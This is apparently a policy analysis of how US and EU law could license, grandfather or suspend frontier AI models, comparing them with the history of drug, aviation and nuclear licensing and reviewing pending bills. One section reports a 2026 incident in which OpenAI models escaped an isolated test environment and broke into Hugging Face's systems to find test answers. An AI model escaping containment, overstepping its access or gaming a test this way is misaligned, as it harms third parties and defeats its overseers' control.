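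Those 27 issues probably affected other old plants too. The Commission did not settle them until its *Final Disposition of the Systematic Evaluation Program Lessons-Learned Issues* (1995), which required no further action from plant owners. An AI regulator could also start with a sample, such as the most widely used models, but it would need a faster way to apply the findings to the rest.

The reactor owners already had licenses, so the Commission could order a shutdown during the review. According to an NRC transcript, seven of the eleven plants then under review still had only provisional operating licenses.

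Congress could give every hosted frontier model a provisional license on the day an AI law took effect. Each developer would have to register the model and accept basic conditions, and officials could suspend the license without waiting for a full review. But a provisional license could last for years, because the rule that kept Indian Point 2 running past its license's expiration date would also apply. If Congress wanted provisional licenses to end on a fixed date, it would have to override that rule, as it did in substance for synthetic nicotine.

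### The EU's August 2027 deadline

Under Article 111 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, developers of general-purpose models marketed before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the models can stay on the market in the meantime. Because the Act requires no approval, a developer that misses the deadline violates the Act but doesn't automatically have to withdraw the model.

This transition may also limit the Commission's power to issue interim orders, because that power depends on an apparent breach of the Act. The developer of an older model could argue that it can't yet have breached duties it doesn't have to meet until August 2027.

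For high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, the Act comes closer to a permanent exemption. Systems sold before the high-risk rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company might therefore put off a major improvement to avoid the rules.

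### Whether short lifetimes solve the problem

Hosted models don't stay at the frontier for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and by December its best public model was Fable 5.2. Suppose a licensing law exempted every model in use on January 1, 2028 but required approval for later versions. If developers retired their hosted models within 18 months, the exemption would no longer cover any hosted models by July 2029.

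That works only if developers retire their old models, and a developer can replace its top model without switching the old one off. Complaints from users can keep an old model available, as they did with GPT-4o. Business customers may want to keep a model they have already tested, and an exemption would give developers another reason to keep selling it.

A deadline would deal with this with little extra work. If Congress ended the exemption after 18 months, developers would need to seek approval only for the old models they still wanted to offer. Officials would also need the power to halt a model during those months, when it might still be among the most capable available.

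### Downloaded weights and their descendants

Short lifetimes don't help with open-weight models. A deadline could stop the developer and large hosting companies from offering an old one, but private copies would keep running.

A licensing law could also make things worse before it took effect, because a developer that expected to need permission might publish its model's weights early. Congress set the tobacco law's cut-off more than two years before it passed the law, so companies couldn't get a permanent exemption by rushing products to market in 2009. An early cut-off would remove part of the incentive to rush out an AI model, but it wouldn't bring back weights published before the law passed. Congress could instead make the rules on publishing weights take effect immediately and give hosted models longer to comply.

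A new model can also inherit an exemption from an old one. The law firm Simmons & Simmons argues in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that the EU's later deadline should cover a model released after August 2025 if it builds on one released before then. The firm thinks it would be farcical to regulate a minor adjustment when the whole original model is exempt for now. It adds that a small company adapting a model may be unable to get the original developer's documentation.

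Those are good reasons to exempt minor changes, but the firm wants the later deadline to cover all modifications. A developer could then take an exempt base model, train it for months with reinforcement learning and release a much more capable model without a review. The EU's deadline limits this problem to two years. Under a permanent exemption, developers could keep building on the same base model for as long as it was useful, much as device makers relied on products from before 1976.

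Congress could prevent this by exempting only the exact weights in use on the cut-off date. The regulator would then test any substantially changed model against the current standard, however old the model it was built from. Developers should still be able to repair a safeguard without losing the exemption, because otherwise they would have a reason to leave known flaws unfixed.

If the regulator found a serious fault in an exempt base model, its decision should also cover the models built on that one. The FDA's drug review worked this way. Many products had entered the market without approval because they were identical or similar to drugs the agency had cleared. When the FDA found one of the original drugs ineffective, companies could no longer lawfully sell the similar ones either. An AI regulator would have more trouble deciding which models count as similar, since further training can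 remove a fault or add a new one. It could presume that every descendant has the base model's fault unless its developer shows otherwise.

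## Whether licensing comes only after disaster

Congress would have to decide what to do about existing models only if it passed a licensing law, and many people think it passes such laws only after people have died. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin write that scholars commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. According to this account, a dramatic event turns public opinion against an unregulated market, and politicians respond.

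The history of drug, aircraft and reactor licensing only partly fits this account. Congress introduced a licensing requirement in these fields four times, in 1902, 1926, 1938 and 1954. The 1902 and 1938 laws each came about eight months after a cluster of deaths, but the 1926 and 1954 laws had no such trigger. The 1958 and 1962 laws also followed disasters, but they changed systems that already licensed aircraft and drugs.

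| Law | Harm beforehand | What already existed | What Congress passed | Time from harm to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | More than 20 deaths from tetanus | Talk, but no bill | Licenses for makers of vaccines and antitoxins | About 8 months |
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | No single civilian disaster | Several failed bills | Licenses for pilots and aircraft | No clear starting point |
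| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 105 deaths from one medicine | A bill stalled since 1933 | Safety review before a new drug's sale | About 8 months |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | No accident at a commercial reactor | A government monopoly | Licenses for private reactors | No clear starting point |
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | 128 deaths in 1956 and 61 in 1958 | A detailed plan | A single agency for air safety and traffic control | 26 months after the first collision, 3 after the last |
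| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Thousands of babies harmed, mostly abroad | A bill pending since 1961 | Proof that a drug works, and explicit approval | Under 3 months after the story broke in the United States |

### Three drug laws

In the fall of 1901, the St. Louis health department distributed diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of a horse with tetanus, and 13 children died. Tetanus also killed people in Camden, New Jersey, who had recently been vaccinated against smallpox. Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, counts nine deaths there, and other counts reach eleven. Junod, an FDA historian, writes that before these deaths "nothing lay on the table but talk". She credits a medical society in Washington with proposing the law that followed.

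Jonathan Liebenau, a historian of the drug industry, concluded instead that the large manufacturers had pushed for federal licensing. Several cities already made their own antitoxin, and after the deaths more health departments considered producing vaccines themselves. A federal license would reassure the public about commercial products and might drive out weaker competitors.

The evidence for this is circumstantial but fairly strong. The bill passed both houses without hearings, debate or a recorded vote, in a Congress that generally disliked regulating business. The same Senate leaders held up a broader food and drug law, which some industries opposed, until 1906. A month after the 1902 law passed, the manufacturer Parke-Davis told officials that no rules could be too strict for it. The deaths still mattered, because without them the companies would have had less reason to fear a government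 takeover of their business.

The 1938 law fits the disaster account much better. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poison, to make a raspberry-flavored liquid. The company checked the liquid's flavor but not its toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the liquid killed 71 adults and 34 children.

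Almost the entire field staff of the FDA, 239 inspectors and chemists, searched for the medicine and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. But the agency's legal basis for seizing it was weak. The company had called its product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, though it contained none, so the FDA could charge it with mislabeling. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the agency would have had no authority to ensure the drug's recovery if the label had read "solution". The Commerce Department improvised in a similar way when it used export controls in June 2026.

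A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for years. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* recounts that after the deaths, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it. Ballentine writes that Congress added the section on new drugs to prevent another such tragedy. Companies then had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In this case, the disaster explains both when the law passed and why it included a licensing requirement.

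FDA officials helped make that connection. Walter Campbell, who ran the agency, publicly argued that the elixir deaths showed the need for control over powerful drugs. According to Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, documents how its officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. On this view, deaths lead to licensing only if somebody also persuades Congress that a license would have prevented them.

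Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, many of whom died soon after birth. Most were in Europe, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, which grew out of hearings on high prices, but it was struggling until The Washington Post reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. *The Real Thalidomide Baby* (Glauberman, 1997) describes how the bill then passed quickly, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

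The best-known requirement of Kefauver's bill, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the danger was its effect on a fetus. Kefauver had written the bill largely to solve a different problem, but it benefited from the public alarm because it was available.

### Aviation companies that wanted rules

Herbert Hoover, commerce secretary in the mid-1920s, called aviation the only industry that favored government regulation. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers that not quite accurate, but many aviation leaders did want federal rules. Airlines faced a skeptical public and couldn't get liability insurance. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says these leaders thought regulation would give people confidence in flying. A federal license could therefore bring airlines customers.

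In 1925 Congress let private companies carry airmail under contract. This attracted large investors, which made the need for regulation more pressing. But aviation bills kept failing because manufacturers distrusted each other and supporters of states' rights feared federal control.

A military accident helped break the deadlock. The Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm in September 1925, and General Billy Mitchell accused the government of criminally neglecting aviation. President Coolidge wanted to avoid the separate air department that Mitchell's allies favored, so he appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. It recommended a civil aviation bureau in the Commerce Department, and Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. The crash affected the timing, but the case for licensing pilots and aircraft was mainly commercial.

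The 1958 law is often linked to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon on June 30, 1956, which killed all 128 people aboard. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident a major factor in the agency's creation. But Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* shows that the planning had started earlier. In December 1955, an outside group called for a major study of aviation's future needs, and President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to lead it four months before the collision. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957.

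Congress then asked for a reorganization plan by January 1959. Two collisions between military and civilian aircraft in the spring of 1958 shortened that schedule, probably by several months. Members introduced bills the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower told Congress that the collision had made him bring forward a proposal he had intended for the next session. Without the Grand Canyon accident, however, Congress might have taken Curtis's advice less seriously.

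### A license that opened the nuclear industry

Nuclear licensing began when the government loosened its control of the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given the government a virtual monopoly, so private companies couldn't build power reactors. The 1954 act allowed them to build reactors if they got licenses.

No reactor accident prompted the change. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes it mostly to international rivalry. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would lead in civilian nuclear power, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Companies wanted access to technical information that the 1946 law had kept secret. Everyone involved knew about the dangers of radiation after the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, but those dangers better explain why there were safety rules than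 why the industry was opened.

Power companies had little reason to resist a license that let them do something previously forbidden, but a licensing law would take away a freedom AI developers already have. Fear of falling behind the Soviet Union was a reason to pass a licensing law in 1954, because the law let companies enter the field. In 2026, opponents of AI regulation use fear of falling behind China as a reason not to pass one.

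Nuclear licensing was also weakened by its origin. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the industry as well as regulate it, and Walker and Wellock conclude that the two jobs were incompatible. In 1956 the commission granted a construction permit for an experimental type of reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had reservations. An AI license designed mainly to help American companies compete could have the same weakness.

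### Disasters that brought no license

Suppose 100 products each cause a deadly accident, and Congress passes licensing laws in response to five of the accidents but not the other 95. Anyone who studied only those five laws would find a disaster behind each one and might wrongly conclude that disasters usually lead to licensing.

The drug industry had such cases before 1937. When Campbell argued for a new law, he cited dinitrophenol, which had killed some users and blinded others; cinchophen, which had caused fatal liver damage; and products containing radium, which had poisoned people. None of these had been enough to get the pending bill through Congress. The elixir killed many people within weeks, a laboratory quickly identified the poison, and simple animal tests would have revealed it. These features may explain why it had more effect, though it's easy to find such reasons after the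 fact.

Disasters and scandals can also lead to laws that don't require licenses. Ralph Nader's criticism of unsafe cars helped bring about federal safety standards in 1966, but carmakers still certify their own vehicles. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed a law on emergency planning and disclosure of chemical hazards but didn't create a federal safety license for chemical plants.

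In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap weigh competing explanations for the 1906 food and drug law. They conclude that reformers who wanted better information about products, companies that wanted an advantage over competitors, and journalists and officials who benefited from public alarm all played a part. Licensing laws could have similarly mixed origins, as the 1902 law did.

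### The July 2026 incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking abilities, looking for the answers to the test. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

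OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Without a government order, it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and blocked researchers' access to it. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess the models' behavior. Both organizations published their findings alongside OpenAI's own report on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

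The disclosure prompted new calls for limits on AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were promoting their emergency-powers bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to a report republished by his office.

In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also asked for a vote on their 2025 bill for testing advanced models, arguing that recent hacking by AI agents left no doubt about the danger. The next day, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards and independent audits.

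Other politicians were unmoved. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before a recess lasting until after the November elections. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills.

The elections improved the bills' prospects. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that AI decided few races outside some local ones, but that the elections made strong legislation much more likely. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

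### Which path AI is on

AI regulation most resembles drug regulation shortly before the elixir deaths. Legislators have bills ready, advocates are pressing for them, and smaller incidents have caused alarm without producing a law. The July hack had no reported deaths, so its political effect looks more like that of dinitrophenol than that of the elixir.

It may be too early to judge that effect. Congress took 257 days to enact a law after the first reports of elixir deaths. The same interval after OpenAI's disclosure would end in early April 2027, about three months into the new Congress.

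The incident also makes a weaker case for licensing than the elixir did. Animal tests would have revealed the poison, so requiring evidence of safety before sale was an obvious remedy. The OpenAI models did their damage during a test, and the company never intended to release the prototype, so the incident better supports containment rules or a developer license than a license required only at release.

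AI developers have less reason than the early airlines to ask for a license. They already have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom evidently trust chatbots without federal certification. OpenAI and Anthropic do want some federal testing, but neither is asking for the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. They could start asking for it if insurers stopped covering unlicensed models, or if banks and hospitals refused to buy them. A public request from several leading developers for mandatory approval would be strong evidence that AI was following aviation's path instead.

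The government's informal control over releases could also push companies toward licensing, somewhat as the nuclear monopoly did. A developer that has to wait for approval without explanation might prefer a license with published standards and a deadline. The resemblance is weak so far because the restrictions in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks. It would become much stronger if Commerce kept several models off the market for months and their developers lobbied for a licensing law to get them back.

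An AI disaster that killed many people would most clearly test the common story that licensing follows disaster. Congress might respond by adding an approval requirement to a pending bill, as it did in 1938, or it might pass only emergency powers or reporting duties, which would be closer to what followed Bhopal.

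## Which American bills would create a permission to suspend

As of early December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only major frontier AI proposal that would clearly require developers to get permission before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act draft comes close. Most of the others would let officials stop a model even though its release needed no permission, and one older bill would require testing without giving anyone the power to act on the results.

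| Proposal | Required before release | Who could stop a model | Ground for stopping it | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger before release; serious and immediate danger at any time | Discussion draft |
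| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Participation in Energy Department tests | No official, once the developer takes part | The developer skipped the tests | Introduced in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A yearly filing by large developers | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No approval | The Commerce Department | The model is dangerous | New version from Rep. Lori Trahan |
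| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutdown | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | Introduced July 23 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still under discussion | The federal government | The model is unsafe | No text published by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | No approval | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Anthropic promised revisions in October |

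### Two earlier attempts

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing AI developers in a 2023 framework, but the framework was an outline, not a bill, and didn't explain how the licensing body would suspend a developer.

Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 had full legislative text and would require less. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to take part couldn't deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

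The bill sets no minimum score for a model, though. A developer could give the department everything it asked for, get terrible results and still release the model. Officials would learn a lot about the model but would have no approval to withhold or withdraw.

### Two bills that act before release

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it "a full-on licensing regime". Private auditors called independent verification organizations would assess models, and a developer would need approval before releasing one. If the evidence was inconclusive, the developer would have to wait. Officials could refuse approval before anyone could download a model's weights. The requirement applies to release, so it wouldn't by itself stop a developer from using an unapproved model internally.

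The approval would also count as a license under the Administrative Procedure Act. Unless Congress wrote different rules, developers would therefore gain the Act's protections against sudden suspension, which they lack today.

The SAFE AI Act is a joint project of Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy. They published an outline in November and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

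The draft in effect requires a license if the developer must wait for the Secretary's answer after the tests. If the developer can go ahead when the Secretary does nothing, the Secretary has a veto instead, much as the FDA does during the 30 days before a drug trial.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These requirements would resemble license conditions, although the developer would hold no license.

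The draft has a separate emergency power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as "targeted" authority for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft would also impose civil penalties for violations and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

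The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Act would serve mainly as a way to issue stop orders. The Secretary could halt a model without results from the new evaluators, but would have to rely on voluntary testing or reports from outsiders.

### Whom the July FRONTIER Act licenses

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. Its five original cosponsors included Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The only licenses in the bill's July text are for auditors.

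A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations. That official would have to revoke an auditor's license if, for example, the auditor lost its independence from the AI industry or its methods became obsolete. A developer using that auditor would have to find another, but the revocation wouldn't take any model offline.

Only "very large" developers would need a licensed auditor, which would report at least every six months. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and recommend corrections if they don't. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do in response. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, but it could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to report or for misleading officials.

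Developers in the "large" tier would face an easier audit than very large developers. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, points out that a large developer's auditor would check whether the company complied with its own safety framework, while a very large developer's licensed auditor would judge whether its practices were adequate.

Section 4(k) comes closest to creating a permission for developers. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only names, offices, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary gets no express power to reject or suspend it on safety grounds. The penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year.

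The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce the reporting and audit duties. A court might therefore stop a release if the developer hadn't published the required report, but the developer could comply by publishing it, without making the model safer.

The definition of "deploy" limits what those reports cover. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Selling API access and publishing weights both count. The definition excludes internal use and giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing. A developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

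Other parts of the bill, including the emergency power, do cover internal use. Large developers would summarize the catastrophic risks of that use for the government, normally every three months, and licensed auditors would examine it at the biggest companies.

The July text would not create a federal release license, and Section 9 would stop states from requiring developers to get certification or other approval for a release as a way of reducing catastrophic risk. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supports the bill because he prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork".

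### FRONTIER's emergency power, clause by clause

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do one of three things:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that isn't publicly available;
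- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An order would then go through these stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.
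2. **Contents.** The order must name the model, describe the danger, give a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting it. It can cover everything the developer does with the model, or only certain users, purposes or missing safeguards.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request one. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
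4. **Expiration.** A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can't issue another on materially the same facts.
5. **Final order.** This requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.
6. **Rescission.** The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets its criteria or the imminent risk ends. If the developer applies for rescission, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.
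7. **Court review.** A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.
8. **Penalties.** Violations cost up to $10 million a day. Willful violations can bring up to 10 years in prison.

The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

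The power in Section 8 has no delayed start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers' other duties would take longer. The rules for auditors and safety frameworks would come within 180 days, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

The word "imminent" may limit the Secretary less than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, that phrase describes the risk rather than the harm. If a model can help build a weapon today, the risk is already present, even if nobody could finish the weapon for a year. A court might read the definition more strictly, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing. The mine inspectors whose orders a review commission overturned had to show that the danger itself was imminent.

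The requirement that the harm come from a single incident is stricter. If a jailbreak let criminals carry out 1,000 separate attacks that each destroyed $2 million of data, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, FRONTIER's predecessor, the Great American AI Act, did not have the single-incident requirement.

Courts couldn't review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days, let the order expire and never have to defend the evidence in court. With a final order, the halt could last 135 days before the first renewal. Meanwhile, a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary could review the Secretary's decision. By contrast, a separate agency can review the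 FAA's emergency suspensions within days.

The bill also gives the Secretary only limited power over open weights. An order binds outsiders only if they knowingly act in concert with the developer, and a company that downloaded the weights earlier and runs them independently probably wouldn't meet that test. The order would also have to be based on a developer's own use or distribution of a model, so Commerce couldn't use this section against an American host simply because it runs a Chinese model.

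### Other stop-order proposals

LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that preceded FRONTIER. The institute thought a similar bill with narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July FRONTIER text narrowed the preemption, and Trahan's revision wouldn't preempt stronger state laws at all. Her revision would still rely on private auditors and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three leading bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

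On the day Obernolte introduced FRONTIER, Congressman Ted Lieu announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with Republican Nathaniel Moran. It would require developers to maintain a working shutdown system, which the July FRONTIER text does not expressly do.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' report on it. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

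Anthropic's draft would give officials the least power to act alone. The company circulated it confidentially until Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators paid by the developers would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

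Commerce would have to petition a federal court for the order and make a detailed case of its own, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

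Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is now. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated research. He attributes its strict limits on the government to Anthropic's experience as a target of the executive branch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to change the draft.

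### The June shutdown under three bills

The July FRONTIER text, Anthropic's draft and the MONITOR Act would each have changed what happened after officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak.

Under FRONTIER, Commerce could have acted on June 12 if training the models took more than 10^26 operations. It would have needed only a preliminary determination that the jailbreak created an imminent catastrophic risk. David Sacks's account of a working cyberweapon might have supported that determination if officials could connect it to a single attack on the required scale, but Anthropic's account of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities would not have supported it.

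To judge Anthropic's argument that other public models could find the same flaws, a hearing officer would have had to reconcile two of the bill's clauses. One counts help with a cyberweapon only if it "is not publicly available", which favors Anthropic. The other excludes publicly accessible information, but only when people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, which favors Commerce.

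The order would have been better than the June letter in other ways. Commerce could have restricted the models' cybersecurity functions for everyone instead of barring foreigners from the models. It would have had to state what Anthropic needed to do to get the restriction lifted. If officials asked for a fix before acting, as Sacks says they did, that might have counted as the required notice. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish a testing method in advance, so there might still have been no general standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify a restriction.

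Anthropic's review rights would have helped it little in June. If the company had requested a hearing on the first day, the Secretary would have had until July 12 to decide, but Fable 5 returned on July 1. If it had applied to have the order lifted, the same Secretary would have answered by June 26. Ordinary court review would have been unavailable throughout. With the real June letter, Anthropic could have immediately asked a court whether the letter exceeded the export-control statute, although its grounds were limited.

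FRONTIER might not have prevented the June letter either. Section 8 would be federal officials' only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But Commerce based the letter on foreign military-intelligence users and emerging technology. If the department gave the same grounds again, it could argue that section 8 doesn't apply.

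The same clause might affect informal pressure. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" frontier releases based on unspecified criteria. The GPT-5.6 launch fits that description, though it is only one case. FRONTIER covers any official action that has the effect of limiting deployment because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that a request backed by a threat qualifies, but it would have to be willing to sue the officials it wanted to satisfy.

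Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Secretary could not have blocked the models by letter. The department would have had to persuade a judge that they posed an imminent risk on the required scale, and Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The judge would also have weighed the loss to hundreds of millions of users. On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have lost or needed time to build a stronger case. That is a good result if the flaw was minor, but if Sacks was right, customers could have kept using a dangerous model while the department prepared its case.

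Under the MONITOR Act, much of the dispute would have come before the launch. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. Under the bill, that testing would have led to a decision on whether to approve the model. A refusal would not have cut off any customers, because none would have had access yet. Evaluators might still have missed the jailbreak before approval, but officials could have compared the new report with earlier test results. If they then suspended the approval, Anthropic could ordinarily have challenged the suspension in federal court, unless the bill provided another route.

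### State laws and federal bills without a halt power

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't expressly let officials order a model offline. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York came closest to a halt power. The RAISE Act its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version rewritten to resemble California's law. Brookings describes California's approach as requiring transparency first, to build evidence for later regulation. California can fine a developer for breaking its published safety framework, which may discourage a release but doesn't stop one. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*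 reports that Illinois requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people may be in imminent danger.

Some federal bills also provide only for gathering information. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for government support in developing tools to pace such research. The bill would help officials see a danger coming, but they would need another law to order a halt.

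### Status in early December

No federal bill creating a general power to halt frontier models had become law by December 4. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's safety bill or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

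Bills expire when a Congress ends, and this one ends on January 3, 2027. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month left. Unless Congress acts unusually fast, he will have to reintroduce it, as will the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act and both versions of FRONTIER. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft open for comment.

Democrats will control both houses in January, so Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they led the Senate talks. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three leading bills with a Republican backer. Trahan says she is still talking with Obernolte, but he hasn't formally joined her revised bill.
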